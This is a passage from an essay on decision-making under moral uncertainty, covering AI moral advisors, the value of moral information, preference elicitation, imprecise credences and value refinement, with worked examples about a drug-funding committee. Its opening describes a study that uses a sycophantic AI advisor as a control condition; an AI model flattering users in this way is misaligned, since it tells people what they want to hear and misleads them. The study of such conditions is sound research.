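*Staying with the Uncertainty* studies artificial moral advisors, meaning language models that people consult about ethical problems. It tests three approaches, called perspective-multiplying, tension-preserving and process-reflecting, that might help someone stay with a hard question instead of rushing to an answer. The controls are an ordinary advisor, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one. Another language model plays the person seeking advice and completes questionnaires before and after the conversation. This makes it easy to compare many conversations, but the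 questionnaires measure changes only in a simulated user. The study does not test whether a real person would think more clearly or just feel less sure.

In *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Atf and Lewis (2025) replaced numerical scores with labels of low, medium or high uncertainty. A program chooses the label by looking for cautious or negative wording in a model's answer. A rule then attaches a sentence of explanation and an action, such as advice to consult an expert when uncertainty is high. On 20 invented medical and legal questions, the program chose the correct label half the time. Labelling every answer "medium" would have been correct 40 per cent of the time.

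There was no user study, and the explanations add little to the labels. Each label has a fixed sentence, such as one saying that the model's confidence is limited and the user should check with a human expert, so the user doesn't learn whether the doubt concerns a diagnosis, a legal rule or a conflict between values. The label is still a confidence score, in words and with only three possible values.

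*The Hard Part Is ∆* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a system that keeps much more of the structure. It would detect when one value can improve only if another gets worse, check whether better measurement would remove the conflict, and record which rule determined the outcome. If the conflict is moral, the system would use expected choiceworthiness within fixed limits on what it may do. The paper describes a small test of whether a system follows this procedure and keeps adequate records. It leaves comparison with independent human judgements to future work.

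Their records would let an outsider check the reasoning, which is valuable because the reasoning can contain mistakes. Hughes and Nguyen say that in a choice between a blunt and a gentle response, both permitted, changing the credences in two theories from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 can reverse which one is chosen. That is true if the stakes are between about 2.3 and 9 times as high for the less likely theory. But they also suggest rescaling every theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, which amounts to Lockhart's proposal. With two options, this gives both theories equal stakes, so the reversal can't happen.

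To find out whether such records improve decisions, researchers could give people a case whose best option depends on something that a score leaves out. One group would see only that the committee is 0.7 confident in option A, while another would see its credences and the stakes on each theory. Both would then learn that B's lead on T2 is 50 instead of 10. If the structured report is useful, more people in the group that saw it should switch to B. The researchers would not need to decide which moral theory is true, because the report's credences and stakes determine which option those people should choose.

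## Which information about values would change the choice, and what is it worth?

In that experiment, the researchers would choose what people learned, but a real committee has to decide what to look into before it votes. A clinical trial, a philosopher's advice and another month of discussion all take time or money. Information can improve the choice only if at least one answer the committee might receive would lead it to choose differently. If the members would fund A whatever they heard, they gain nothing by delaying the vote, however unsure they are.

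MacAskill and colleagues stress that an answer to a moral question improves a decision only if it changes what people do. They give the example of Jonny, who sells ice cream and can hire a stall by the beach. If he is too lazy to hire it even in fine weather, a forecast is worth nothing to him. People can still want an answer for reasons other than making a better choice. They may want peace of mind, or a public committee may need to show patients that it took the question seriously.

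### The value of a certain answer

The *value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. Decision analysts use it for questions of fact. MacAskill and colleagues extend it to *moral information*, which is anything, such as an argument or an experience, that should change one's credence in a fundamental moral claim. The simplest case is *perfect information*, where a person learns for certain which theory is true. If best(T₁) is the score of the highest-scoring option on T₁, and so on for the other theories, then

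value = P(T₁)best(T₁) + … + P(Tₙ)best(Tₙ) − highest expected choiceworthiness now.

The terms before the minus sign are what she can expect if she learns the truth and then chooses. The last term is what she can expect if she chooses now.

With two options, we can calculate the value of resolving an uncertainty more simply, by multiplying the probability that the option she would now reject is really better by its average lead in the cases where it is. This works whether the uncertainty is about a fact or a value weight, so we can apply it to all four committees whose chairs reported 0.7 confidence that A is better.

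| Version | Choice now | Answer that would change it | Probability of that answer | Average gain from changing | Value of a certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Equal stakes | A | T2 is true | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| 2. Unequal stakes | B | T1 is true | 0.7 | 10 | 7 |
| 3. Unknown fact | A | The benefits fade | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| 4. Unknown weight | A | The weight on severity is above 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

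Suppose a month's delay would harm patients by the equivalent of 1 unit. The first three committees should wait a month for an answer they can be certain of, but the fourth should vote now, because B is only slightly better even when the weight favours it. The information is worth the same in versions 1 and 3, but one committee would be waiting for moral argument and the other for a trial. In version 2, the members should expect to hear that T1 is true, which is the answer that would change their choice.

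The value of an answer also depends on which other options are available. If the committee in version 1 could split its budget and score 9 on both theories, it would do so, and a certain answer would raise its score only from 9 to 10. The value of that answer falls from 3 to 1 because the compromise already avoids most of the loss from not knowing which theory is right.

Free information can't have a negative value for someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness, since she can ignore it. Its value is highest when her options have equal expected choiceworthiness. In version 2 this happens at a credence of 0.83 in T1, where learning for certain which theory is true is worth 8.3. At a credence of 0.5, where she is most uncertain between the two theories, it is worth only 5.

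### A foundation choosing between people and hens

MacAskill and colleagues consider a foundation leader with $10 million to give to one of two causes. A grant to the Against Malaria Foundation would provide one extra year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. A grant to campaigns to persuade companies to stop keeping hens in cages would let 3,800 hens spend their lives, about a year each, outside cages for every $100, or 380 million hens in all.

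The leader is certain of consequentialism and knows how much a healthy human year is worth. She is 99 per cent certain that keeping a hen out of a cage has no moral value, and has 1 per cent credence that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If hens matter this much, the campaigns are worth 3.8 million human years. Their expected value is therefore 38,000 years, well below 100,000, so she should give the money to the malaria charity.

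A conclusive answer has a 1 per cent chance of showing her that the campaigns are better by 3.7 million years. It is therefore worth 0.01 × 3,700,000 = 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at $100 a year, assuming she has other money to pay for the inquiry. If she had to pay for it out of the $10 million, she should be willing to spend up to 27 per cent of that sum, because the remaining 73 per cent would do as much good in expectation with the answer as the whole sum would without it.

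The leader's 99 to 1 split has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, compared with 0.88 for each drug committee, so by the usual measure she is hardly uncertain. If her credence that hens matter were 50 per cent, her entropy would be 1 bit, but she would already be funding the campaigns and a certain answer would be worth 50,000 years. The value of a certain answer peaks at about 97,000 years when her credence is 2.6 per cent, because the two grants are then tied. The question with the highest entropy is therefore often not the one most worth answering.

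She can't become certain, so MacAskill and colleagues suppose that she consults the philosophical literature, and that the majority view among philosophers is right 90 per cent of the time whichever answer is true. There is a 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 chance that hens matter and most philosophers think they do, and a 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 chance that hens don't matter but most philosophers think they do. The total chance that she finds a majority in favour of hens is therefore 10.8 per cent. If she finds one, her credence that hens matter should rise to 0.009/0.108, or 8.3 per cent. The campaigns' expected value then becomes about 317,000 years, and she should switch to them.

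The expected gain is 0.009 × 3,800,000 − 0.108 × 100,000 = 23,400 years, or $2.34 million. (The book gives 23,263 because it rounds the 8.3 per cent before multiplying.) If the evidence in the literature goes against hens, her credence falls to 0.11 per cent and she gives to the malaria charity as planned.

| Reliability of the literature | Chance it favours hens | Her credence if it does | Value in healthy years | Value in dollars | Share of a fixed budget |
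|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | 37,000 | $3.7 million | 27% |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 23,400 | $2.34 million | 19% |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 3,000 | $300,000 | 2.9% |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0 | $0 | 0% |

As the literature becomes less reliable, its value to the leader falls to zero while it is still some evidence about whether hens matter. She puts the odds at 99 to 1 against. The campaigns gain 37 times as much if hens matter as they lose if hens don't, so she should switch to them once the odds against are shorter than 37 to 1. That requires evidence that improves the odds by a factor of at least 99/37, or about 2.7. A source that is right 70 per cent of the time improves them by 70/30, or 2.3, which changes her credence but not by enough to change her choice. The literature must be right more than about 73 per cent of the time to have any value to her, and each percentage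 point above that is worth $136,000.

Even at 90 per cent reliability, she would move $10 million to hens while about 92 per cent sure that it would do no good. Anyone who objects to fanaticism will also object to paying millions for evidence about so improbable a view, since an estimate of what information is worth is only as sound as the decision rule used to calculate it.

The value of information about values also depends on the exchange rate between theories. In the foundation case, MacAskill and colleagues assume that a human year is worth the same on both views. But they observe elsewhere that someone who comes to believe that all animals are equal could either raise the value she gives to animals or lower the value she gives to people. In their example, Harry is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal, which score 99 and 10 on ordinary morality. If equality raises the value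 of animals, the scores on that view are −9,900 and 10, but if it lowers the value of people, they are −0.99 and 0.001.

Suppose Harry has credence 0.05 in equality. If equality raises the value of animals, he should order the vegetarian meal, and learning for certain whether equality is true is worth 0.95 × 89, or about 85 units. If equality instead lowers the value of people, he should order the chicken, and learning the answer is worth about 0.05 units. As with amplified theories, Harry would have to divide his credence between the two versions.

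The numbers in the foundation case are partly invented, but the costs were realistic and the credences resemble views that the Open Philanthropy Project, a real foundation, might once have held. MacAskill and colleagues note that most foundations pick a cause and then spend almost nothing on investigating whether it was morally the right one.

### Paying with time

Getting moral information can take time as well as money. In another of the book's examples, a student from a poor family could work for a charity and save 100 lives in developing countries, or become a lawyer and improve the lives of 22 relatives by 30 per cent each. She is 95 per cent confident that a benefit to her family counts a hundred times as much as the same benefit to strangers, and 5 per cent confident that they count equally. If one unit is the value of a stranger's life on her likelier view, the law career scores 0.3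 × 22 × 100 = 660. The charity career scores 100 on that view and 10,000 on the other, so its expected score is 595.

She should therefore become a lawyer, but knowing the answer for certain would be worth 0.05 × (10,000 − 660) = 467 units. That would justify studying ethics for up to 41 per cent of a forty-year career, or a little over sixteen years. MacAskill and colleagues don't advise her to do this, because that figure is the most time an answer could justify, not the time she would need to find one. She might learn most of what she needs in a few years. People often achieve more later in their careers, so the years she would lose at the end may also be worth more than the average year.

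Information has no value if it arrives after an irreversible choice. MacAskill uses human extinction to show how much this can matter. Suppose someone has credence 0.8 that adding people to the world is bad and 0.2 that it is equally good, and that 200 trillion people will live if humanity survives. She would expect extinction to be good. But if three centuries of research would settle the question, waiting would be better. It would add 30 billion lives too many if adding people is bad, an expected loss of 24 billion units, but save 200 trillion lives if adding people is good, an expected gain of 40 trillion. The expected gain is more than 1,600 times the expected loss. This assumes that people will still be able to act on what they learn, and that research makes moral views more accurate. On a smaller scale, a one-year drug contract has the same advantage over a five-year one if the committee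 expects to learn anything useful in the meantime.

### Learning only part of the answer

A committee can rarely learn everything at once. To value the answer to one question, let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on be its possible answers, and let best(*x*₁) be the highest expected choiceworthiness of any option after learning *x*₁ but nothing else. Then

value of learning X = P(*x*₁)best(*x*₁) + … + P(*x*ₙ)best(*x*ₙ) − highest expected choiceworthiness now.

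Suppose the committee in version 2 is unsure how seriously wrong it would be to pass over the sickest if T2 is true. B's lead on T2 is equally likely to be 10 or 90, which averages 50, so the committee should fund B. If the members learn that the lead is 10, A's expected lead becomes 7 − 3 = 4 and they should switch to A. If they learn that it is 90, they should still fund B. Learning the lead before choosing is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 = 2.

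Learning which theory is true is worth 7, as before. Learning both is also worth 7, not 9, the sum of their separate values, because once the members know which theory is true, they know which drug is better and don't need to know by how much.

The answers to two questions can also be worth more together than separately. Suppose the committee is considering a new programme that is justified only if the sickest have a special claim and the treatment works in severe cases. The first is a moral question and the second a factual one. The programme is worth 10 if both are true and −11 otherwise, while doing nothing is worth 0. Each has a probability of 0.5, independently of the other.

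The programme's expected value is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 11 = −5.75, so the committee should do nothing. If the members learn only that the moral claim is true, the expected value rises to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 11 = −0.5, and they should still do nothing. The same is true if they learn only that the factual claim is true. Learning whether just one of the claims is true is therefore worth 0, but learning whether both are true is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

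If the committee valued each question separately, it would find neither worth investigating. But once it knows that one claim is true, learning whether the other is true is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The committee should therefore investigate in stages and stop if the first answer is no. If each inquiry costs 1 unit, investigating both from the start gives a net gain of 0.5. Investigating the second only after a favourable first answer costs 1.5 on average and gives a net gain of 1. When the probabilities are equal, the committee should start with the cheaper question, whether it is moral or factual.

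### Choosing the next question

Computer scientists have studied how a program should choose what to ask a person whose preferences it does not fully know. This closely related problem is easier than moral inquiry because the person normally has the answers, but the program still has to find the few questions whose answers could change the decision.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, developed a method for women deciding whether to have a prenatal test. Two tests could detect Down's syndrome but increased the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate test was also riskier. Doctors had often recommended testing to every woman over 35, although the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about the possible outcomes.

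The program starts with a probability distribution over the values a woman might hold, estimated from other women's answers. It finds the best strategy for that distribution, asks the question with the highest value of information, and updates the distribution. It stops when its expected loss from not knowing her exact values falls below a chosen limit. The questions are *standard gambles*, in which she chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. If the best and worst outcomes score 1 and 0, her choice shows whether she values the guaranteed outcome at more or less than *p*.

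Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable *p* for a question of this kind is always one where two strategies tie. For example, suppose the drug committee's members think every weight on severity between 0.5 and 0.8 is equally likely. A and B tie at 0.7, and the members currently expect A to be ahead by 0.5. Learning whether the weight is above 0.7 would give them a one in three chance of switching to B, with an average gain of 0.5, so the answer is worth about 0.17. If they asked about 0.65 instead, they would switch to B after a yes even though A is better at weights between 0.65 and 0.7, so that answer is worth only 0.125.

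In tests on the recorded preferences of 51 pregnant women, which covered 108 outcomes, the program asked an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, when it used a looser limit on expected loss. The average loss was then at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a stricter limit, it asked 5.9 to 9 questions and the average loss was at most 0.015. Because the sample was small, Chajewska and colleagues had to assume that a woman's values for different outcomes were unrelated, which they thought unrealistic.

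Their program also calculates the value of each question as if it were the last. This can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together, as the new treatment programme shows, but calculating the value of every possible sequence takes too long. Wang and Boutilier face the same difficulty in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. They also consider questions one at a time, although they recognise that a sequence can be worth much more than the combined value of its individual questions.

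Wang and Boutilier's program chooses an option without using probabilities. It keeps a range of possible values and recommends the option that minimises the greatest regret. They compared several ways of choosing questions that reduce this regret. One picks the question whose less helpful answer reduces it the most, but this method often stalls because every available question may have an answer that brings no immediate improvement. Another averages the improvement from the two answers, but it can choose a question at the edge of the range, where the more helpful answer is impossible. The most successful method weights each improvement by the probability of the answer.

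In simulated auctions for three goods, the cautious method stalled within five questions. The greatest possible regret then averaged 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual loss averaged 0.3. With the probability-weighted method, the greatest possible regret fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, and the actual loss fell below 0.1 after five. This method uses probabilities only to choose questions, so bad estimates may waste time but don't invalidate the limit on regret. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues also use the greatest possible regret, for products that can be configured in many ways for users with different preferences.

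The drug committee can use this method if its members accept the range from 0.5 to 0.8 but won't say how likely each weight is. If they fund A now, their greatest possible regret is 1. Asking whether the weight is above 0.7 reduces this to 0 whatever the answer. Asking whether it is above 0.65 settles the choice only if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the weight could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.8, and the committee's best option is to fund B, with a greatest possible regret of 0.5.

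A member whose own weight is close to 0.7 may find the better question harder to answer, but a mistake would do little harm because at a weight of 0.69, A is ahead by only 0.1. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* points out that even relevant information may barely improve a decision, and that one can safely ignore it if getting it takes more effort than the improvement is worth.

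### Does a structured description identify the right question?

The four committees give some support to the idea that a structured description shows what information would settle a decision. If the description names the source of the doubt and includes the stakes, it shows which answer would change the choice and the most that answer could be worth.

Credences without stakes don't show which information would change the choice. A report that listed only T1 at 0.7 and T2 at 0.3 would fit both version 1, where the useful answer would lead to B, and version 2, where it would lead to A. It would also fit a case where T2 gives the sickest a special claim but A still comes out ahead, so there is no reason to ask which theory is true.

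The members must also list their options correctly, because the best question to ask about a value depends on what they can choose. When the committee could also fund C, the programme for a few gravely ill patients, A was best up to a weight of about 0.65 and C was best above it. Asking about 0.7 would then not always settle the choice, because after a "no" the weight could still be on either side of 0.65. When A and B were the only options, asking about 0.65 was worse than asking about 0.7.

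The description also doesn't show whether anyone can answer the question. Versions 1 and 3 have the same credences and stakes, so a certain answer is worth 3 units in both. A source that gives the right answer with probability *r*, whichever answer is true, is worth 10*r* − 7 units to either committee, or nothing if *r* is 0.7 or lower. A trial that is right 95 per cent of the time is worth 2.5 units to the committee in version 3. If moral argument is right 75 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.5 units to the committee in version 1. The committees' structured reports would differ only in their labels, but the committee in version 3 would have five times as much to gain from the inquiry available to it.

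The hardest requirement to meet is a correct list of theories. In version 1, suppose the members have overlooked a theory on which funding A would be a much more serious wrong, putting B ahead by 100. If they should give it credence 0.05, taken from T1, A's expected lead is 6.5 − 3 − 5 = −1.5 and they should fund B. They couldn't learn from any calculation based on T1 and T2 that they should look for this theory. Yet some of the most useful moral arguments introduce a consideration nobody had thought of, and the formula can't be used to value an answer that is not on the list.

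A structured description is therefore most useful for ruling questions out. If no answer to a question could change the choice, either alone or together with answers to the others, the members can stop discussing it. They can also say what answer would be needed to change the choice, such as "the weight on severity is above 0.7". Whether to pay for an inquiry depends on its reliability, which the description doesn't include.

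### Can anyone know how reliable moral inquiry is?

Jonny has fifty ice-cream cones to sell at a profit of $1 each if it is sunny. The stall costs $10, and there is an even chance of rain. A perfectly accurate forecast is worth $5 to him, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth $2.50. He can check the 90 per cent figure by comparing last year's forecasts with the weather, but the foundation leader has no comparable record for philosophers' views about hens.

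MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people use their own experience instead. Someone who has studied ethics can count the months she spent studying and the times she changed her mind, then estimate how much those changes affected the value of her decisions. Someone who hasn't can ask people who have. MacAskill reports in his thesis that philosophical arguments moved him from a very high credence that eating factory-farmed animals is permissible to a very high credence that it is seriously wrong. He considers that information nearly as valuable as certainty would have been.

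But people may change their minds more often or less often than they should. Christian Tarsney objects that a person may change her view because she is overconfident and gives each new argument too much weight. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that overconfidence also stops people from changing their minds when they should, and that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo make moral beliefs harder to change. These arguments don't show which error is larger, and a person who judges her old views by her new ones will naturally think she has improved.

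They also note that some views are more common among philosophers than among the public, such as the view that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. This could be because philosophers have heard more arguments or because people with certain views are more likely to become philosophers. If the leader already knows which way philosophers lean, her 1 per cent should take account of it, and she would learn nothing new by counting their opinions in the literature, so she would need to learn something from the arguments themselves.

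A single reliability figure may mislead, since an inquiry can be better at detecting real wrongs than at avoiding false alarms. MacAskill and colleagues leave open which error is more likely in philosophy, and assume for simplicity that the two are equally likely. If *a* is the probability that the literature favours hens when they matter, and *b* the probability that it favours them when they don't, the literature's value to the leader is 37,000*a* − 99,000*b* healthy years, or zero if this is negative.

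Suppose the literature would support the moral claims of hens 90 per cent of the time if hens mattered, and 30 per cent of the time if they didn't. The literature would then be worth 3,600 years. A more conservative literature that supported those claims 60 per cent of the time if hens mattered, but only 5 per cent of the time if they didn't, would be worth 17,250 years. The leader should therefore worry most about how easily philosophers can argue persuasively for a false conclusion.

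Another objection is that talk of reliability presupposes *moral realism*, roughly the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. MacAskill answers that the method only requires moral claims to be true or false and people to have better or worse evidence about them. A subjectivist, who thinks that moral truth depends on what a person would want after full reflection, can accept both. He adds that a subjectivist should be more optimistic about finding the answer, since she only has to work out what she values. However, her answer may then be of little use to anyone else, and a committee would have several answers to find. MacAskill argues that people who reject the method's assumptions entirely can't be certain they are right, and that it would matter greatly if they were wrong.

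MacAskill and colleagues conclude that further research on moral questions is one of the most important priorities of our time. They estimate that the world spends less than 0.05 per cent of its income on this research, and they cite the influence of Locke, Mill, Marx and Singer. That influence shows that moral philosophy can change what people do. But for information to have value, the changes it leads to must also be likely enough to be right, given the stakes, and the influence of these philosophers does not measure that likelihood. MacAskill warns that a philosopher who spreads attractive but bad arguments could do great harm.

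Without an exact figure for a source's reliability, a committee can still calculate how reliable the source would need to be and judge whether that is plausible. The leader needs a source that is right about 73 per cent of the time, and the committee in version 1 needs one that is right more than 70 per cent of the time. If the members doubt that any philosopher could meet this standard on such a disputed question, they should vote now. If they think a day's discussion might meet it, and a day's delay would do almost no harm, they should have the discussion first.

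## What if no information about values would settle the decision?

Suppose the drug committee's members have held their discussion and still say only that the weight on severity lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Their choice depends on whether the weight is above 0.7, and none of them expects another meeting to answer that. They could be in this position for any of three reasons.

There may be no exact weight to find, as Levi thought was sometimes true. The formula for the value of information then doesn't help, because it averages over a question's possible answers and this question has none. Or there may be an exact weight, but the available evidence about it doesn't narrow the members' range. Or each member may already be sure of her own weight. If half of them think it is 0.6 and half think it is 0.75, and they have shared all their arguments and experiences, the range describes disagreement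 within the group, and no member is unsure of the weight.

A committee member may find it hard to tell whether a question has no answer or has one that is out of reach. She can still ask her colleagues what would change their minds. If one says that a month on the ward might, the committee can try that. If nobody can think of anything, more inquiry into the weight is pointless, whether or not an answer exists.

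### Evidence that leaves a range where it was

Suppose the members have no idea whether the sickest have a special claim (T2), and represent their ignorance by every credence from 0 to 1. They then hear an argument that would convince them with probability 0.9 if T2 is true and 0.1 if it is false, and it convinces them. Someone who started with an exact credence *p* in T2 should now have the credence

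0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)).

A credence of 0.5 rises to 0.9, and one of 0.1 rises to 0.5. But the committee has to update every credence in its range. Credences of 0 and 1 don't change, and every value in between can be reached from some starting credence. The range therefore still runs from 0 to 1, and would even after a hundred such arguments. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. The statistician Peter Walley accepted the result, since a range from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance and we shouldn't expect it to be of much practical use. He pointed out that people with slightly narrower ranges can learn. If the committee's range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the same argument moves it to between 0.5 and 0.99, which would nearly settle a choice with equal stakes in favour of drug B. Rinard holds that the full range is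 never a legitimate state of belief. Others would discard any credence function that gave a very low probability to the observed evidence, though nobody has worked out this proposal in detail.

These replies depend heavily on the ends of the initial range. If the committee had started with 0.01 to 0.99, the argument would have moved the range to 0.08 to 0.999 and left the choice open. The members would need a reason to start at 0.1 rather than 0.01, but they adopted a range because they had no such reasons. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, argues that inertia is a much more general problem than philosophers had realized. He also thinks it is difficult to avoid without compromising the idea that motivated ranges, that beliefs should be no more precise than the evidence warrants.

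### Evidence that widens a range

Learning something can also turn an exact credence into a range, which philosophers call *dilation*. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. You know that ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but not how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it at random. Your credence that the marble is black should be 0.5, because all twenty marbles were equally likely to be drawn and half of them are black. If you then learn which urn the marble came from, your credence becomes the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever urn it was.

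A moral question can have the same structure. Suppose the committee is sure that exactly one of two programmes treats patients fairly, but has no idea which. If a coin toss selects a programme, the members have credence 0.5 that it is the fair one until they see its name. After that, their credence is a range from 0 to 1.

Dilation undermines the guarantee that free information can't hurt. The statistician I. J. Good proved this guarantee in 1967 for people with exact credences who maximise expected utility. It holds because looking at the evidence first lets them pick the best option for each possible result, instead of one option for all of them.

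In the urn example, suppose you can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. If you don't know which urn it is, the bet has an expected value of 1. Bradley and Steele treat your range as a committee that includes Mrs Black, who thinks all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White, who thinks they are all in Y. If Mrs Black could place the bet herself, she would want to know the urn, because she would then bet if it was X and refuse if it was Y, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Mr White would also want to know, because he would bet if it was Y and refuse if it was X.

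But neither of them controls what the committee does next. They will disagree whichever urn they hear about, and Mrs Black can't predict who will get their way. From her point of view, the committee might refuse the bet when the urn is X and take it when the urn is Y, which would give an expected result of −0.5. Good's proof applies to each member separately, on the assumption that she will make the later choice, and that assumption is false in a divided committee.

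How much dilation harms the committee depends on its decision rule. Under the best-worst-case rule, the committee would refuse the bet after learning the urn, because the bet might then be worth −1. It would get 0 instead of 1, so it should pay any fee below 1 to avoid finding out. Under maximality, which excludes an option only if another does better on every credence function, the committee may pay to stay ignorant but doesn't have to. Bradley and Steele prove that looking at free evidence is always permissible under this rule, and they argue that no plausible rule for ranges does better.

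Mrs Black and Mr White had agreed on 0.5 only because the coin toss cancelled out their opposite views, and the evidence undid that. A real committee can prepare for this by agreeing before it sees the evidence how it will choose afterwards. If Mrs Black and Mr White commit to taking the bet whichever urn they hear about, the bet is still worth 1 to each of them, and neither has a reason to pay to avoid the evidence.

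### Splitting an option instead of weighing values

London and Mohseni suggest that people who can't settle how to weigh their values should examine their options more closely. Their theory of *value refinement* begins with someone who has described her options coarsely. For example, a doctor is deciding whether to tell a patient about a grave diagnosis today or wait until he asks. "Telling him today" covers many different acts, and she hasn't yet thought about how they differ.

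In a *binary refinement*, she replaces one act with two more specific acts that exclude each other and together cover everything the original included. She doesn't yet know how she will score them. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the scores she will give them after thinking about it, and let *q* be the probability that she performs the first, given that she performs the original act. London and Mohseni require two things of her expectations.

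According to the *refinement reflection principle*, her present score for the act must equal the score she expects it to have after she has refined it:

present score = expected value of [*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂].

If she expected that telling him today would look better after more thought, she should already have scored it higher. The other requirement, *refinement uncertainty*, is that she gives some probability to *u*₁ and *u*₂ differing.

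Suppose she scores telling him today at 6 and waiting at 5. She thinks there is an even chance that how she tells him makes no difference, in which case both forms of telling him score 6. Otherwise one form scores 8 and the other 4, and she would be equally likely to use either if she told him without distinguishing them. The average is 6 in both cases, as the reflection principle requires. But if she distinguishes the two forms first, she can choose the better one, so her expected score is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7.

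London and Mohseni prove that costless refinement of the act she currently ranks highest has a strictly positive expected value if both requirements hold and each form of the act has some chance of occurring. If she chooses the coarse act, she gets the weighted average of the values of its two forms. If she can choose between the forms, she gets the higher value, which is above the average whenever the two values differ. If each further refinement also meets the requirements, she can expect to gain from that too.

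Someone might object to the reflection principle because it governs distinctions the doctor has not yet drawn. Vallinder argues that changes in belief are much less constrained when they come from becoming aware of new possibilities than when they come from ordinary learning. If he is right, a reasonable person might break the principle, and the theorem would not apply to her.

### A way out of a dilemma

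London and Mohseni are interested in the dilemma where two values favour different acts. Suppose the doctor scores her options separately for honesty and compassion, but can't say how to weigh them against each other. Telling the patient today scores 6 for honesty and 3 for compassion, and waiting scores 4 and 5. If compassion has weight *w* and honesty has weight 1 − *w*, telling him scores 6 − 3*w* overall and waiting scores 4 + *w*, so she should tell him if *w* is below 0.5 and wait if it is above.

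She then thinks about how she would tell him. She could do it in person, with his daughter there and time for questions, or phone him between appointments. Until now she has thought these equally likely.

| Option | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Tell him today | 6 | 3 |
| Wait until he asks | 4 | 5 |
| Tell him today, in person with his daughter | 7 | 6 |
| Tell him today, by telephone | 5 | 0 |

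The two ways of telling him average 6 and 3, so her original scores were fair. But telling him in person scores higher than waiting on both honesty and compassion, so she should do it however the two are weighted. She has not learned how honesty compares with compassion, and she no longer needs to. This is useful if the comparison has no answer or if she thinks making it would be wrong.

Refinement can help even if no form of an act is better than the alternative on both values. Suppose the two ways of telling him had scored (7, 4) and (5, 2), which also average (6, 3). The first still scores lower than waiting on compassion, but it is better overall for any weight on compassion below 0.75, up from 0.5 before refinement. If the doctor's weight ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, the first way is better than waiting throughout that range.

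### How far does refinement go?

The finer acts must be within the agent's control. London and Mohseni acknowledge that people can imagine finer distinctions than they can act on. If the daughter's presence depends on whether her flight lands, the doctor cannot choose "telling him with his daughter there", and telling him today still scores 6 and 3. The doctor could wait until the flight lands, but then she would be waiting for ordinary factual information.

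The theorem also doesn't determine which distinction she should draw. She could divide "telling him today" by the room, the hour or the words she uses, and each division has a positive expected value if there is some chance that it matters. The proof doesn't cover an act she currently ranks lower, either. If she is sure that every way of waiting scores between 4 and 5.5, and telling him scores 6, she gains nothing by thinking about how to wait. London and Mohseni treat options nobody has thought of yet as forms of a catch-all act, "something else". To apply the theorem to that act, she would have to give it a score, and that score would have to be the highest on her list.

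They prove that refinement resolves a dilemma "with positive probability" if the agent's expectations allow for a form that is better on both values. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the probability may be tiny. They call the condition mild because an agent fails it only if she is certain that no such form exists, which they think would take precise knowledge of how her values divide up. But knowing an upper limit on what is possible would be enough. In the doctor's original description, each option's scores add up to 9. If she knew that no form of telling him could total more than 9, she could be sure, without examining any of them, that none would match waiting on both values and beat it on one.

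A committee dividing a fixed budget may face a limit like this. If it has already eliminated waste, it can give the sickest another place only by taking one from someone else. Refining its options helps the committee most when they are still vague, because it probably hasn't checked for waste yet.

Thinking also takes time, and London and Mohseni give a rule for when to stop. It applies when the time for each refinement has the same value and each refinement is expected to gain less than the one before, with the gains shrinking towards zero. The agent should keep refining as long as the next expected gain is at least the value of the time it takes. If the doctor expects gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the time for each refinement is worth 0.3, she should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 0.9.

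The rule can fail if the gains don't shrink steadily. Suppose one distinction adds only 0.1 by itself but makes possible another that adds 2, and drawing each one subtracts 0.3. The doctor would gain 1.5 overall from drawing both, but if she considered only the next distinction, she would see a net loss of 0.2 and never start. She also has to estimate what she will gain from a distinction before drawing it, which seems harder than estimating the reliability of a weather forecast.

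### Parties who want different parts of the same thing

When people disagree after sharing all their evidence, refinement may reveal something they can trade. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. Suppose the seeds hold 0.8 of the orange's value for the arborist, and the rind holds 0.8 for the baker. If they cut the orange in half, each gets 0.5 of its value. If the arborist takes all the seeds and the baker takes all the rind, each gets 0.8.

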